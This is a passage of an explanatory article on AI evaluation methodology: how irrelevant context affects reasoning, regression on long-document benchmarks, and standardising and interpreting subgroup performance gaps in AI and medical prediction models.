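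| Model | Maths accuracy | Maths reasoning length | Science accuracy | Science reasoning length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% → 67.8% | −43% | 85.1% → 82.1% | −44% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% → 67.0% | −32% | 84.1% → 82.6% | −44% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% → 64.0% | −51% | 78.3% → 57.6% | −66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% → 80.3% | −14% | 89.6% → 89.6% | −16% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% → 70.8% | −21% | 81.6% → 78.0% | −31% |

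Every model reasoned for less time on both benchmarks, but the loss of accuracy varied a lot. Gemini's science score didn't change, and its 2.5-point drop in maths could be due to chance, while gpt-oss-120b lost more than 20 points in science.

The type of text seems to matter less here than in the lookup experiments. When the researchers replaced Shakespeare with proofs of olympiad maths results, Qwen's score went from 67.8% to 68.0% and gpt-oss-120b's from 64.0% to 63.5%. The proofs look much more relevant to the problems than a play does, though they were not meant to help solve them.

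Most of the missing reasoning was checking. On easier maths problems, an older model, Qwen3-32B, reached its first candidate answer about 12% sooner when the prompt was padded with irrelevant text, but its reasoning after that point was 36% shorter. To test whether the padding caused this directly, the researchers took reasoning that was almost finished, removed its last 64 tokens, and had the model continue with different amounts of padding in the prompt. The model stopped within 64 tokens 21% of the time with no padding, 26% with 128 tokens of padding and 46% with 16,000. It continued from the same reasoning in all three cases, so the padding must have made it more likely to stop.

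Shorter reasoning probably explains only part of the lost accuracy. When the researchers made Gemma recheck its answers to the padded maths problems, its accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the padding still there and to 71.8% with it removed, close to the original 72.7%. Qwen3.5-27B improved only from 67.8% to 69.3% even with the padding removed, well below its original 74.5%.

A training experiment suggests the same. The researchers trained a small model, Olmo 3 7B, on examples with irrelevant text until such padding barely shortened its reasoning. Adding 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare still lowered its accuracy on 500 maths problems from 96.1% to 93.8%. Before the extra training, the same padding lowered it from 94.5% to 91.4%.

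Adding a few hundred tokens of irrelevant text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and much longer padding shortened it by about half. Some of the effect therefore comes from having any unrelated text in the prompt, rather than from the prompt's length.

### Adjusting for evidence and reasoning

Padding experiments use artificial inputs, but Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, studied naturally long documents and used regression to adjust for properties other than length. Their benchmark, LURCH, has 6,550 questions from 17 sources, including financial reports, scientific papers and novels, with inputs of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens.

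For each question, the researchers identified the evidence, meaning the passages that support the answer. They then measured three properties.

**Evidence scope** is the share of the input that the evidence takes up. If L is the length of the input and S is the total length of the evidence, both in tokens, then

scope = S / L

**Evidence dispersion** describes how widely the evidence is spread. If H is the distance from the start of the first piece of evidence to the end of the last, then

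dispersion = (H − S) / (L − S)

This is the share of the irrelevant text that lies between pieces of evidence. It is 0 if all the evidence is in one place, and 1 if the evidence stretches from the start of the input to the end.

**Reasoning depth** is the number of steps in the longest chain where each step depends on the one before. To say which of two films came out first, a model has to look up both release dates and compare them. The lookups don't depend on each other, but the comparison depends on both, so the depth is two.

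Suppose a 100,000-token document has two relevant passages of 500 tokens each, with 39,000 tokens of other text between them. The scope is 1,000 / 100,000 = 1%, and the dispersion is 39,000 / 99,000 = 0.39. In LURCH, half of the questions have a scope below 0.66%.

Sorting the questions into groups that match on length and on all three properties would leave too few in each group. Regression avoids this by assuming a simple relationship and fitting it to all the questions at once. The model here is

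expected score = σ(a_source + a_model + b₁ × length + b₂ × scope + b₃ × dispersion + b₄ × depth)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) keeps the result between 0 and 1. The first two terms allow some sources to be harder than others and some AI models to be better than others. The researchers took logarithms of the four properties and rescaled them so that one unit is one standard deviation.

Each coefficient b estimates how the score changes with one property when the source, the AI model and the other three properties stay the same. The coefficient for depth is −0.10, so one standard deviation more depth would lower an expected score of 85% to about 83.7%.

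### One or two points

Qin and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B, and averaged three answers per question from each. The table shows the predicted change in score, in percentage points, when a property moves from its 25th to its 75th percentile within a source. The last column covers only the nine sources where depth differs between those two percentiles. In the other sources, the method counts the effect of depth as zero, which makes the average effect across all sources look smaller. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

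| Property | All 17 sources | Nine sources where depth varies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input length | −1.66 [−2.49, −0.83] | −2.12 [−3.19, −1.06] |
| Evidence scope | −2.14 [−3.07, −1.20] | −2.72 [−3.90, −1.54] |
| Evidence dispersion | −1.10 [−1.84, −0.36] | −0.77 [−1.28, −0.25] |
| Reasoning depth | −1.60 [−2.35, −0.85] | −3.02 [−4.44, −1.61] |

The paper's abstract describes scope, dispersion and depth as "strongly negatively correlated" with performance at a fixed length. None of the intervals includes zero, which is strong evidence that the associations exist, but they are small, at roughly one to three points. Adding all three properties to a regression that already included the source, the AI model and length reduced its prediction error by only 0.58%, far less than including each question's source did.

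The abstract also describes a sharp decline with length when the evidence is dispersed and relative stability when it is not. The estimated loss is 2.0 points for questions with high dispersion and 1.1 points for those with low dispersion. The difference of 0.9 points is statistically significant, but "sharp" overstates a loss of 2.0 points.

There are good reasons to think the true effects could be larger. Lengths vary little within many of the sources, and only about a third of the questions could double in length without exceeding their source's range. Two AI annotators also gave the same depth for only 66% of questions, so the depth labels are unreliable, and random labelling errors usually shrink an association.

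The selection of questions probably matters too. Where a source didn't mark the evidence, the researchers kept a question only if an AI model answered it correctly from the evidence alone in all three attempts. This removes many of the hardest questions. The four models averaged about 85% on the rest, which makes it harder to tell what makes a question difficult.

The average also combines opposite results from different models. Greater scope was associated with lower scores for three of them, but with a score 1.55 points higher for Gemini (95% interval 0.42 to 2.68). Some patterns also depend heavily on one source. Among questions with widely dispersed evidence, models scored 6.7 points lower on those with high depth than on those with low depth, relative to the average for each question's source. Without SciTrek, a set of questions about scientific papers, the gap shrinks to 0.8 points.

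Qin and colleagues say that their results are associations, not causal effects. Regression can adjust only for measured properties. If longer reports in the same source also use more technical language, the coefficient for length will include some of the effect of that language.

### Padded inputs and naturally long ones

The LURCH coefficient for length does not predict what padding would do, even if the regression has no missing confounders. It describes a change in length with scope held fixed, so a document that doubles in length must also contain twice as much evidence. Padding adds no evidence, so doubling the length this way cuts the scope in half. If c₁ and c₂ are the coefficients for a doubling of length and of scope, the regression's prediction for padding is

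c₁ − c₂

before the σ function turns it into a score, and leaving dispersion unchanged. Both coefficients are negative, so subtracting c₂ offsets part of the loss. The predicted harm from padding is therefore smaller than the length coefficient alone suggests.

LURCH also can't show how lengthening a short input affects performance, because its shortest inputs have 32,000 tokens. The two small models in the first padding experiment had already lost most of their accuracy on some tasks by 30,000 tokens.

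Together, the experiments provide good evidence that irrelevant text can lower performance, although the effect varies widely between models and tasks and is sometimes close to zero. The breakdowns show that models often do worse on naturally long inputs, but much of that decline may come from the content. Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, was tested on CL-bench and in the Shakespeare experiment. In the Shakespeare experiment, the padding lowered its score on each benchmark by about a twentieth, while on CL-bench, most models' solve rates fell by at least 60% between the shortest contexts and the longest. The comparison is rough because a model can easily ignore Shakespeare in a maths prompt, while a CL-bench task may require details from anywhere in the context.

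The more useful test depends on the decision. A law firm that wants to know how well a model reads 200-page contracts should test it on real 200-page contracts, so that the score reflects whatever makes long contracts hard. A developer deciding whether to delete old search results from an agent's prompt needs the padding experiment, because the task is the same whether or not the results are deleted.

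A psychiatrist can't use either test to decide whether to give a model a patient's full record or only the latest notes. Unlike padding, the older notes may contain useful information, and comparing patients who have long records with patients who have short ones would mix the effect of the notes with differences between the patients. A better test is to run the model on both versions of each patient's record and compare the results.

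*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out that shortening an input without checking its content can remove the evidence the model needs, and the resulting drop in scores may look like a benefit of long inputs. When the study removed only irrelevant text, keeping a quarter of the input, Claude Haiku's score on a long-document reasoning test rose from 0.196 to 0.279. Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 already scored near the maximum, so the test could not show whether shorter inputs would help them.

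LURCH marks the evidence, so researchers could run a similar experiment on natural documents. They could remove irrelevant passages from each document in stages, keep all the evidence, and compare the model's scores on the same question. Qin and colleagues suggest varying the surrounding text in this way as future work. The experiment would show whether length does more harm when the evidence is widely spread, without assuming that questions from the same source are otherwise alike.

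## What a gap means when the subgroups differ in other ways

Evaluators can't change a patient's age the way they can delete irrelevant passages from a document. When they find a gap between age groups, they are therefore comparing different people, who may also have different illnesses.

Researchers disagree about what such a gap means. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021) defines bias as a difference in performance for or against a subpopulation, which makes the gap itself the defect. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) takes the same view. In its tests, the rate at which a model wrongly reported a chest X-ray as clear differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

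Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues (2022) state the opposing view in their title, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*. For example, older patients may have several conditions at once, and both radiologists and AI models might make more mistakes on their X-rays.

### Standardisation

Suppose a model gets 90% of easy items right and 60% of hard ones, whichever group they come from.

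| | Share of easy items | Score on easy items | Score on hard items | Overall score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 80% | 90% | 60% | 84% |
| Group B | 40% | 90% | 60% | 72% |

The 12-point gap comes entirely from the mix, which is also what drives Simpson's paradox. Standardisation removes it by giving both groups the same weights:

standardised score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

Here s_k is the group's score on items of kind k, and w_k is a weight that all groups share. If easy and hard items each get a weight of one half, both groups score 75% and the gap disappears.

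The choice of weights matters when the model's accuracy also differs between the groups on the same kind of item. Suppose the model gets only 55% of group B's hard items right. B's overall score is then 69%, 15 points below A's. With A's mix of items, B would score 83%, and the gap would be one point. With B's mix, A would score 72%, and the gap would be three points. The weights should match the material the reader cares about.

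An ordinary benchmark average also chooses a mix, usually without saying so. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, estimated the difficulty of every item in 25 benchmarks from the results of many models. They then compared each benchmark with an even spread of difficulty. In ten of the 25, items would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the difficulty range to produce an even spread. Sun and colleagues prove that a mismatch between a benchmark's mix and the intended one can distort the difference between two models by at most

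steepness × distance

The steepness is how fast the difference between the models changes with difficulty, and the distance is how far the average item would have to move. If the true difference is larger than the steepness times the distance, the benchmark ranks the models correctly. They recommend an even spread only when nobody knows what mix to expect in use.

Standardisation is impossible if one group has no easy items, because there is nothing to reweight, and it is imprecise if the group has only a few items of some kind. For example, if only 20 of 100 items from group A are hard, giving those 20 a combined weight of 60% raises the standard error of A's score from 3.7 points to 6.7. Evaluators who want to adjust for many properties at once usually use regression, as the LURCH study of long documents did.

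The difficulty labels also have to be independent of the model's own results. If "hard" means the model got the item wrong, both groups will score 100% on easy items and 0% on hard ones, and any gap within each difficulty level will vanish. Labels based on other models' results are better, but they can still make a weakness that all the models share look like item difficulty.

### Why the best possible predictor can score unequally

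Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that a gap can remain even with the best possible model. They study models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient will develop a disease, and assume the goal is accurate prediction for every group. The best possible model assigns each person the true probability of the outcome, given the recorded information.

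Suppose some patients have a 10% risk of the disease and others a 40% risk, and the records contain nothing else that would help. Both risks are below 50%, so the most accurate prediction for everyone is "no disease". It is right for 90% of the low-risk patients and 60% of the high-risk ones. If 80% of group A and 40% of group B are low-risk, accuracy is 84% for A and 72% for B, the same gap as before. More training data would not help, because the predictions are already based on the true risks. The only way to equalise accuracy without new information would be to make worse predictions for group A.

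Whether evaluators can adjust for such a gap depends on how the groups differ. This example is a case of covariate shift, where the groups have different mixes of inputs but the same input implies the same risk in both. Comparing people with the same inputs then removes the gap.

Under label shift, the outcome is more common in one group, but people with the outcome have the same mix of inputs in both groups, and so do people without it. Suppose 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones have a fever, and half of group A but only a tenth of group B is sick. A model that predicts sickness from fever alone is right for 80% of the patients in each group. But a fever means an 80% chance of sickness in A and only a 31% chance in B. A model that is also given the patient's group can therefore raise its accuracy in B to 90% by predicting that nobody there is sick, although it then misses every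 sick patient in B.

With label shift, comparing people who have the same outcome removes any gap, as long as the model doesn't use group membership. Neither comparison works in general if the disease looks different in the two groups, or if something missing from the records raises one group's risk. Comparing people with the same predicted risk works in those cases only if the model makes the best possible predictions for each group.

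### The weighted comparison

Pfohl and colleagues turn this into a test. For group B, it works as follows:

1. Choose what to hold equal, which can be the inputs, the outcome or the predicted risk.
2. For each person in the whole population, estimate the probability that someone with the same value belongs to group B.
3. Average the model's performance over the whole population, using these probabilities as weights. The weighted population now has group B's mix.
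4. Subtract this average from the model's actual performance on group B. A result near zero suggests that the chosen property explains why B differs from the population.

In the disease example, suppose each group has 100 patients. Of the 120 low-risk patients, 40 belong to B, so each low-risk patient gets a weight of 1/3. Of the 80 high-risk patients, 60 belong to B, so each high-risk patient gets a weight of 3/4. The weighted population has 40 low-risk and 60 high-risk patients. The model's accuracy on it is 72%, the same as on B, so the difference is zero.

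These weights always lie between 0 and 1. Reweighting group B to match the whole population would instead require dividing by the probabilities, so a patient of a kind rare in B could dominate the result.

One drawback of the weighted comparison is that the population includes group B, so the difference it shows can be much smaller than the one between the groups. Suppose the model were right for only 55% of B's high-risk patients. A direct comparison with A, using B's mix of patients, would show a gap of three points. The weighted comparison would show only 0.75 points, because B supplies three quarters of the high-risk patients in the population.

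### Simulations and two census tasks

Pfohl and colleagues simulated seven settings with two groups, training models on 50,000 people in each setting and testing them on 20,000. The results generally matched the theory. For models that did not use group membership, adjusting for the inputs removed the performance difference between groups under covariate shift, and adjusting for the outcome removed it under label shift.

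Adjusting for the inputs also removed the difference when the two groups had almost no inputs in common, but this result is much less informative than it looks. If group B's members can be identified from their inputs, the weighting selects only group B, so the test compares group B with itself.

The researchers then used California census records to predict two outcomes for six racial and ethnic groups. The first was whether a working adult earned more than $50,000, which was true of 20% of Hispanic people and 50% of white people in the data. The second was whether someone on a low income had public health insurance, and the share who did ranged from 29% of Asian people to 51% of Black people.

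In the income task, the recorded inputs, such as occupation and education, explained more of the performance differences, and adding group membership as an input improved the model's predictions only slightly. In the insurance task, the recorded inputs generally did not explain the differences, and adding group membership improved predictions for nearly every group. The income task therefore looks closer to covariate shift. In the insurance task, group membership probably stands in for something missing from the records, but the test doesn't identify it.

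### When an adjustment excuses a bad model

Pfohl and colleagues warn that their test can make a badly fitted model look acceptable. Under covariate shift, even a poor model will pass when evaluators adjust for the inputs, as long as it ignores group membership, because it performs equally badly on the same inputs in both groups.

The example with easy and hard items has the same problem. The 12-point gap is the product of a 40-point difference in the share of easy items and a 30-point difference in score between easy and hard items. If a better model got 85% of the hard items right, group A would score 89% and group B 87%, and the gap would shrink to two points with the same mix of items.

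This matters more for language models than for medical prediction. Nobody can fully predict a patient's future from today's records, so some errors are unavoidable. But most benchmark questions have a known answer, so a model that scores low on the hard ones can usually be improved.

*Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional* (2026) separates two possible reasons for a model's weak result in a subgroup. The model may do worse than its own predicted risks imply, which is a fault in the model, or the members' risks may be so similar that even a correct model has trouble telling them apart.

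Another check is to use measures that don't depend on how common the outcome is. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) examined how well a model detected enlarged hearts in 15 automatically discovered subgroups. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92%, which could partly reflect differences in how common the condition was. But sensitivity, the share of actual cases that the model detects, ranged from 10% to 98%, and those differences cannot explain that range by themselves. Differences in severity might still explain it, since a subgroup with mostly mild cases would have lower sensitivity even if the model treated identical X-rays the same way.

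### Choosing which items to analyse

Evaluators can also create or distort a gap by leaving items out. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) studies this in research on faithfulness, the degree to which a model's written reasoning reflects the process that produces its answer. Some researchers measure related properties only on questions the model answered correctly.

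Pan and Pan gave models arithmetic problems with several linked steps. They then changed an intermediate value and checked whether the model gave the correct new answer, which they counted as faithful. GLM-5.3 passed this check on 50.7% of 1,000 problems. On the 515 problems it had originally answered correctly, it passed on 58.1%, so looking only at correct answers raised the score by 7.4 points. The increase follows from the pass rates for correct and incorrect answers:

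(58.1% − 42.9%) × 48.5% = 7.4 points

The 42.9% is the pass rate on problems that GLM-5.3 had answered incorrectly, and the 48.5% is their share of all problems.

Part of the reason is that correct answers come disproportionately from easier problems. Problems with more steps had fewer correct answers and fewer passes, and differences in the number of steps accounted for 3.1 points of the increase (42.8%). The other 4.2 points remained in comparisons between problems with the same number of steps. All four models with accuracy below 100% scored higher on correct answers alone, but the increase was statistically significant for only two.

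Selecting only correct answers can also change a comparison between models. Over all problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 55.5%, 4.8 points more than GLM-5.3, though this lead could be due to chance because DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted only 200 problems. On correct answers alone, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 57.9% and GLM-5.3 scored 58.1%. The lead disappeared because GLM-5.3 got more problems wrong, and excluding those problems removed more of its low scores.

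The check may not measure faithfulness. The model solves each edited problem from scratch, so a pass may mostly show that it is good at arithmetic. The point about selection still holds, because it applies to any score that tends to be higher on correctly answered items. The 88% accuracy reported for BiDAF on questions with distractors was too high for a similar reason.

Selection can even create a correlation between two otherwise unrelated properties. Suppose a model reasons soundly on half of the questions and has memorised the answers to half, that the two are independent, and that either is enough to get a question right. Among the questions it gets right, it has memorised the answers to half of those it reasons soundly on and to all of the rest. An evaluator who sees only correct answers could wrongly conclude that memorisation makes sound reasoning less likely. Pan and Pan also describe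 this risk, but they detected no use of shortcuts in their main runs.

Records can also go missing before the evaluation starts. In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, the data included only half of the people with the outcome in one group and a quarter in the other, but 80% of the people without the outcome in both groups. Among people whose true risk was 50%, the outcome rate in the remaining records would be 38% in the first group and 24% in the second. A model that fits those records perfectly would underestimate the risk in both groups, and by more in the second. Testing it on records selected the same way would not reveal the problem.

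### Adjusting for a consequence of the factor

The opposite mistake is to adjust for too much. Suppose a model scores 80% on questions in English and 70% on the same questions in Swahili. The tokenizer splits the Swahili text into twice as many tokens, and this extra length accounts for four points of the ten-point gap. If an evaluator holds the number of tokens fixed, the measured gap shrinks to six points, although the model is still ten points less accurate for Swahili speakers.

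Adjusting for token count can also introduce a new distortion. A Swahili question has about half as much content as an English question with the same number of tokens, so it may well be easier. The adjusted gap could then be even smaller than six points, or reverse.

A useful test for whether to adjust for a property is whether changing the factor would also change that property. Translating a question changes its token count but not its subject, so someone who wants the total effect of language should adjust for subject but not for token count. A developer deciding whether to build a better tokenizer does need to separate the effect of length, but running the same questions with different tokenizers or added padding would be safer than adjusting for token count.

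### Items that favour one group of models

An overall adjustment can miss problems with particular questions. Psychometricians, who study the design of tests, look for these with differential item functioning. An item shows it if two groups have different chances of getting the item right even when their overall ability is the same. In the simplest model,

chance of a correct answer = σ(ability − difficulty)

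where σ again keeps the result between 0 and 1. Differential item functioning means that the item's difficulty depends on the group.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) applied this to translated benchmarks, using the answers of about 100 models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. The study first adjusted for some languages being harder overall, using the questions whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages as a reference. After this adjustment, 48.3% of the maths questions tested and 31.8% of the questions on academic and professional subjects were still significantly harder or easier than in English. If a model had a 50% chance of answering one of these questions correctly, that chance shifted by roughly 38 percentage points on average. Part of a language gap may therefore come from particular translations, which could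 be checked and corrected.

The result depends heavily on what counts as the same ability. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) looked for differences between 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models on HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. When they matched models on their overall ability to refuse, 13 of 398 items favoured one developer's models. Only one item remained when they matched models separately for direct requests, requests within a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text.

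This could mean that the overall score mixes different abilities, but it doesn't show that the developers' models behave alike. If one developer's models are better at refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, matching on copyright scores will hide that difference. Stewart and colleagues give the same warning.

In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) tested whether such items affect leaderboards. They compared models from five families, including Llama and Qwen, on five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they kept the half of the items that least favoured any family after adjusting for ability, while preserving the mix of subjects and difficulty. They chose these items using models from one set of uploaders and tested the reduced benchmarks on models from another.

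The table covers pairs of models from different families whose original scores were within one point of each other. It shows how often the two models swapped ranks on the selected half and on random halves with the same mix.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Swapped on the selected half | Swapped on a typical random half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BBH | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
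| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On the first four benchmarks, but not on WinoGrande, selecting the items caused many more swaps than shortening the test did. The overall rankings changed little on all five, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.95, so the problem mainly affects models with similar scores.

No family gained consistently across the benchmarks, and near-tied models from the same family also swapped more often than on random halves, though the increase was smaller. A different method of adjusting for ability gave smaller effects on the first four benchmarks, where swaps were 7.5 to 23.1 percentage points more common than on random halves. The selected items are not necessarily fairer, because some of the removed items may have measured a family's real strengths. But a one-point lead over a model from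 another family is weak evidence that a model is better when a different choice of items could easily reverse the lead.

### Unequal results with an explanation, and equal results without one

People who treat gaps as defects can reasonably reply to all these adjustments that users get the unadjusted results. In the first example, the model gives wrong answers to 28% of group B's questions and 16% of group A's. Group B's questions are harder, but that doesn't make the wrong answers less harmful to group B.

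The explanation still helps the developer choose a remedy. If the mix accounts for the whole gap, the developer should improve the model on hard items generally. Each ten-point improvement on those items would raise B's score by six points and A's by two. If a gap remains after standardisation, the model may need work specifically on the lower-scoring group's material. A report that gives both the raw and standardised gaps serves both purposes.

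The case for adjusting for confounders is equally strong when subgroup scores look equal. Suppose a model scores 72% on both group C and group D. In group C, 40% of the items are easy, and the model gets 90% of the easy items and 60% of the hard ones right. In group D, 80% of the items are easy, and the model gets 80% of the easy items and 40% of the hard ones right. The model does worse on both kinds of item in D, but D's larger share of easy items hides this.

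The mix can even make a disadvantaged group appear better served. In *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026) examined a model that predicts which patients will keep using opioids long after surgery. They measured its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who keeps using opioids than to one who doesn't. The AUC was 0.93 for Black patients and 0.86 for white patients, although earlier research had found that Black patients get worse access to opioids and less suitable treatment.

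The Black patients in the study varied more in predicted risk and other health problems, which makes patients easier to rank. When Ladhania and colleagues compared the Black patients with white patients who had similar characteristics, the AUC for the white patients rose to 0.88 or 0.89, depending on the matching. The remaining difference was not statistically significant, but the matched groups were much smaller, so differing patient characteristics may explain only part of the original gap.

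A model can be equally accurate for two groups and still treat one unfairly if it predicts the wrong thing. *Refined Exclusion in Medical AI* (2026) describes a widely used algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. According to *Transforming medical device clinical trials with agentic AI*, correcting this raised the proportion of Black patients identified for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. Comparing how accurately the algorithm predicted costs for each group could have missed the problem, because the scores could have been equal.
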